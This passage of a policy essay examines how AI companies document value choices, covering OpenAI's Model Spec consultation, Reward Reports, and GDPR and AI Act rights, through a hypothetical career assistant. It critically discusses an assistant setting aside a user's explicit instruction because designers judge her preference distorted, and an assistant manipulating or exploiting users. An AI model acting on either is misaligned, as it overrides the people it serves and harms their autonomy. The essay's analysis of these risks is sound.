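A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show whether disagreement was spread across all participants or concentrated among some of them. OpenAI cautions that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

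The participants didn't read or discuss the whole document. To propose changes, a researcher or a reasoning model had to work out which general rule would explain people's rankings and comments. This is value learning on a small scale, and it has the same difficulties. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding whether comments on single conversations support a general rule isn't an exact science, and that to be certain it would have to go back and ask people about the proposed change. It didn't do that with the final proposals, so participants couldn't tell the company if it had misunderstood them.

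OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, deferred others and set some aside. The reviewers also considered questions the participants hadn't been asked, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI made the participants' data public. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 update included several improvements based on the participants' input. The exercise gave 1,000 people some influence over the company's defaults, which is more than most users of AI systems have, but it didn't allow them to reject a rule or require OpenAI to answer them.

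### Who chose it, on what grounds, and what it changed

People can hold a company to account for an assumption only if they can find out who chose it, why, and what difference it made. The designers' record for Lena's group covers only the difference it made. The designers could add that the head of product decided in March to count community ties as people's own, because users had complained that the assistant treated their families as an obstacle.

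The entry should name a role whose holder can change the assumption and must reply to objections. If it names only "the company", nobody in particular has to answer. If it names the engineer who entered the default, users will complain to someone who can't change it.

Readers can't dispute a definition of values that researchers never wrote down, and research papers seldom include one. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and others of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them.

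*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) made one of the more detailed proposals, a document prepared in advance to help stakeholders and regulators deliberate about what a learning system should optimise. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed this into a document that designers revise after release. They reason that a system's effects change as people respond to it and as designers retrain it, so a single description soon goes out of date. They also hold that choosing what to optimise is often a political decision.

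A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, its goals, its relations with institutions and stakeholders, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers have to explain why they chose each performance metric and where their criteria came from. They also state the conditions under which their measurements are valid, which for the career assistant would mean defending its anchor, and whether and how users can contest the system's decisions. The maintenance section lists events that should prompt a revision, such as an audit demanded by a group with the power to require one, and ends with a changelog of what the designers altered and why.

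Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports on four systems, and worked with the designers of one of them, Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Their questions included which stakeholders had a say in the chatbot's specification and which could veto its public operation. The examples show that designers can answer such questions, but they don't show that a Reward Report has ever led a company to change an assumption because somebody objected. The template has no question about counterfactual baselines or about whose stated preferences a system may discount, so designers would have to add these questions for the career assistant.

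The nearest current equivalents are the specifications that companies publish for their models' behaviour. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that greater intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, so people need written rules that they can debate. It adds that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The table compares what OpenAI publishes with the questions in a Reward Report.

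| What people need to know | What a Reward Report asks | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assumption | Who deploys the system, and who else has a role | Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve it |
| On what grounds | Why the designers chose each metric, and where their criteria came from | Commentary within the Model Spec, and articles about its design |
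| What it changed | How behaviour would differ under other specifications, and what each revision altered | Dated updates, and tests of how well models follow the rules |
| How to object | Whether users can contest decisions, and how | Feedback forms and public consultation |

Both forms of documentation describe a whole system better than they show how one assumption affected one person's results. Lena could read either in full and still not know why the management jobs had moved.

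### Inferred preferences in a published specification

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains rules about when a model may act on preferences that a user hasn't stated. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority, in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are fixed. Guidelines cover matters such as style, and a model may set them aside because of context, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Only explicit instructions can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI explains in its 2026 article that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

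An inferred preference can therefore override some of OpenAI's own defaults, but overriding what the user has said is different. If Lena writes "hide management jobs" and her history suggests that she reads about them at night, her message takes precedence in the order of authority, because a user's instruction ranks above a guideline.

The rules leave one way around an explicit instruction. A model should disregard an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and should respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. This is sensible if Lena types "hide all jobs" when she obviously means all management jobs. But a designer who thinks her preference is distorted might also call her instruction mistaken, and the order of authority doesn't distinguish a typo from a disputed view about her upbringing. A specification could prevent this by stating that an instruction is mistaken only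 if it fails to express what the user now wants, and that the model should ask her to find out.

OpenAI also explains that the Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, including features such as memory, where much of what an assistant infers about someone could be stored. Production models don't yet fully follow the specification, so a rule in it is evidence of what the company intends but doesn't guarantee how Lena's assistant will behave. The company has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, when it changed its guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things.

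### What European law covers

European law gives people some rights they can enforce, unlike the promises in published specifications. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments about someone, in that case an examiner's comments on an exam script. The assistant's guess about what Lena wants is therefore very likely her personal data, but an anonymous statistic about her group is not.

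| Provision | What it could give Lena | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Access to data about her, and information about the logic of certain automated decisions | Yes, since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | Yes, since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 21 | A right to object to some kinds of profiling | Yes, since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions made by automated means alone | Yes, since 2018 |
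| AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on certain harmful manipulation and exploitation | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems | Formally since August 2026, but probably of little use before December 2027 |

These rights fit some challenges better than others. Nadia can use Article 16 to correct the entry about her community ties. Ruth can object under Article 21 if the company justifies its profiling by its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop profiling her unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. If it relies on her consent instead, she can withdraw it.

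Lena's dispute fits less well, because she is challenging the claim that a different childhood is a guide to her present wants, not an inaccurate fact about her. Her best route may be Article 22. Where it allows an automated decision because of a contract or explicit consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. But the article covers only decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding every promotion from her might qualify, but reordering a list probably wouldn't.

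The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to show how different personal data would have changed the result. For Lena, that could mean learning that the assistant would have treated her differently if she had grown up elsewhere, but she still wouldn't learn why the company thinks this should matter.

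The GDPR's rights belong mainly to individuals, but Article 80 lets people ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. It also lets member states allow such organisations to act without being asked. This gives people with a shared history some way to act together, though they would have to show a breach of data protection law. Showing that a system relies on a questionable theory of autonomy would not be enough.

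Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, including targeted job advertising, and decisions about promotion. The Act would more clearly cover an employer's tool for choosing whom to promote than an assistant that only helps Lena search.

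The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as employment. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from these duties, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules take effect. Even when Article 86 clearly applies, it gives people a right to an explanation but not a right to have an assumption changed.

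Article 5 already bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system causes significant harm or is likely to. They might cover an assistant that exploits Lena's poverty to push her into a ruinous job, but they don't stop a company from inferring that her preferences are distorted, or from acting on that inference openly and harmlessly.

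The first ban also contains a counterfactual baseline, because the technique must lead someone to take a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken". If Lena's employer provided the assistant and it manipulated her into accepting a promotion, a regulator would have to decide whether "otherwise" means with no assistant or with one that told her the truth.
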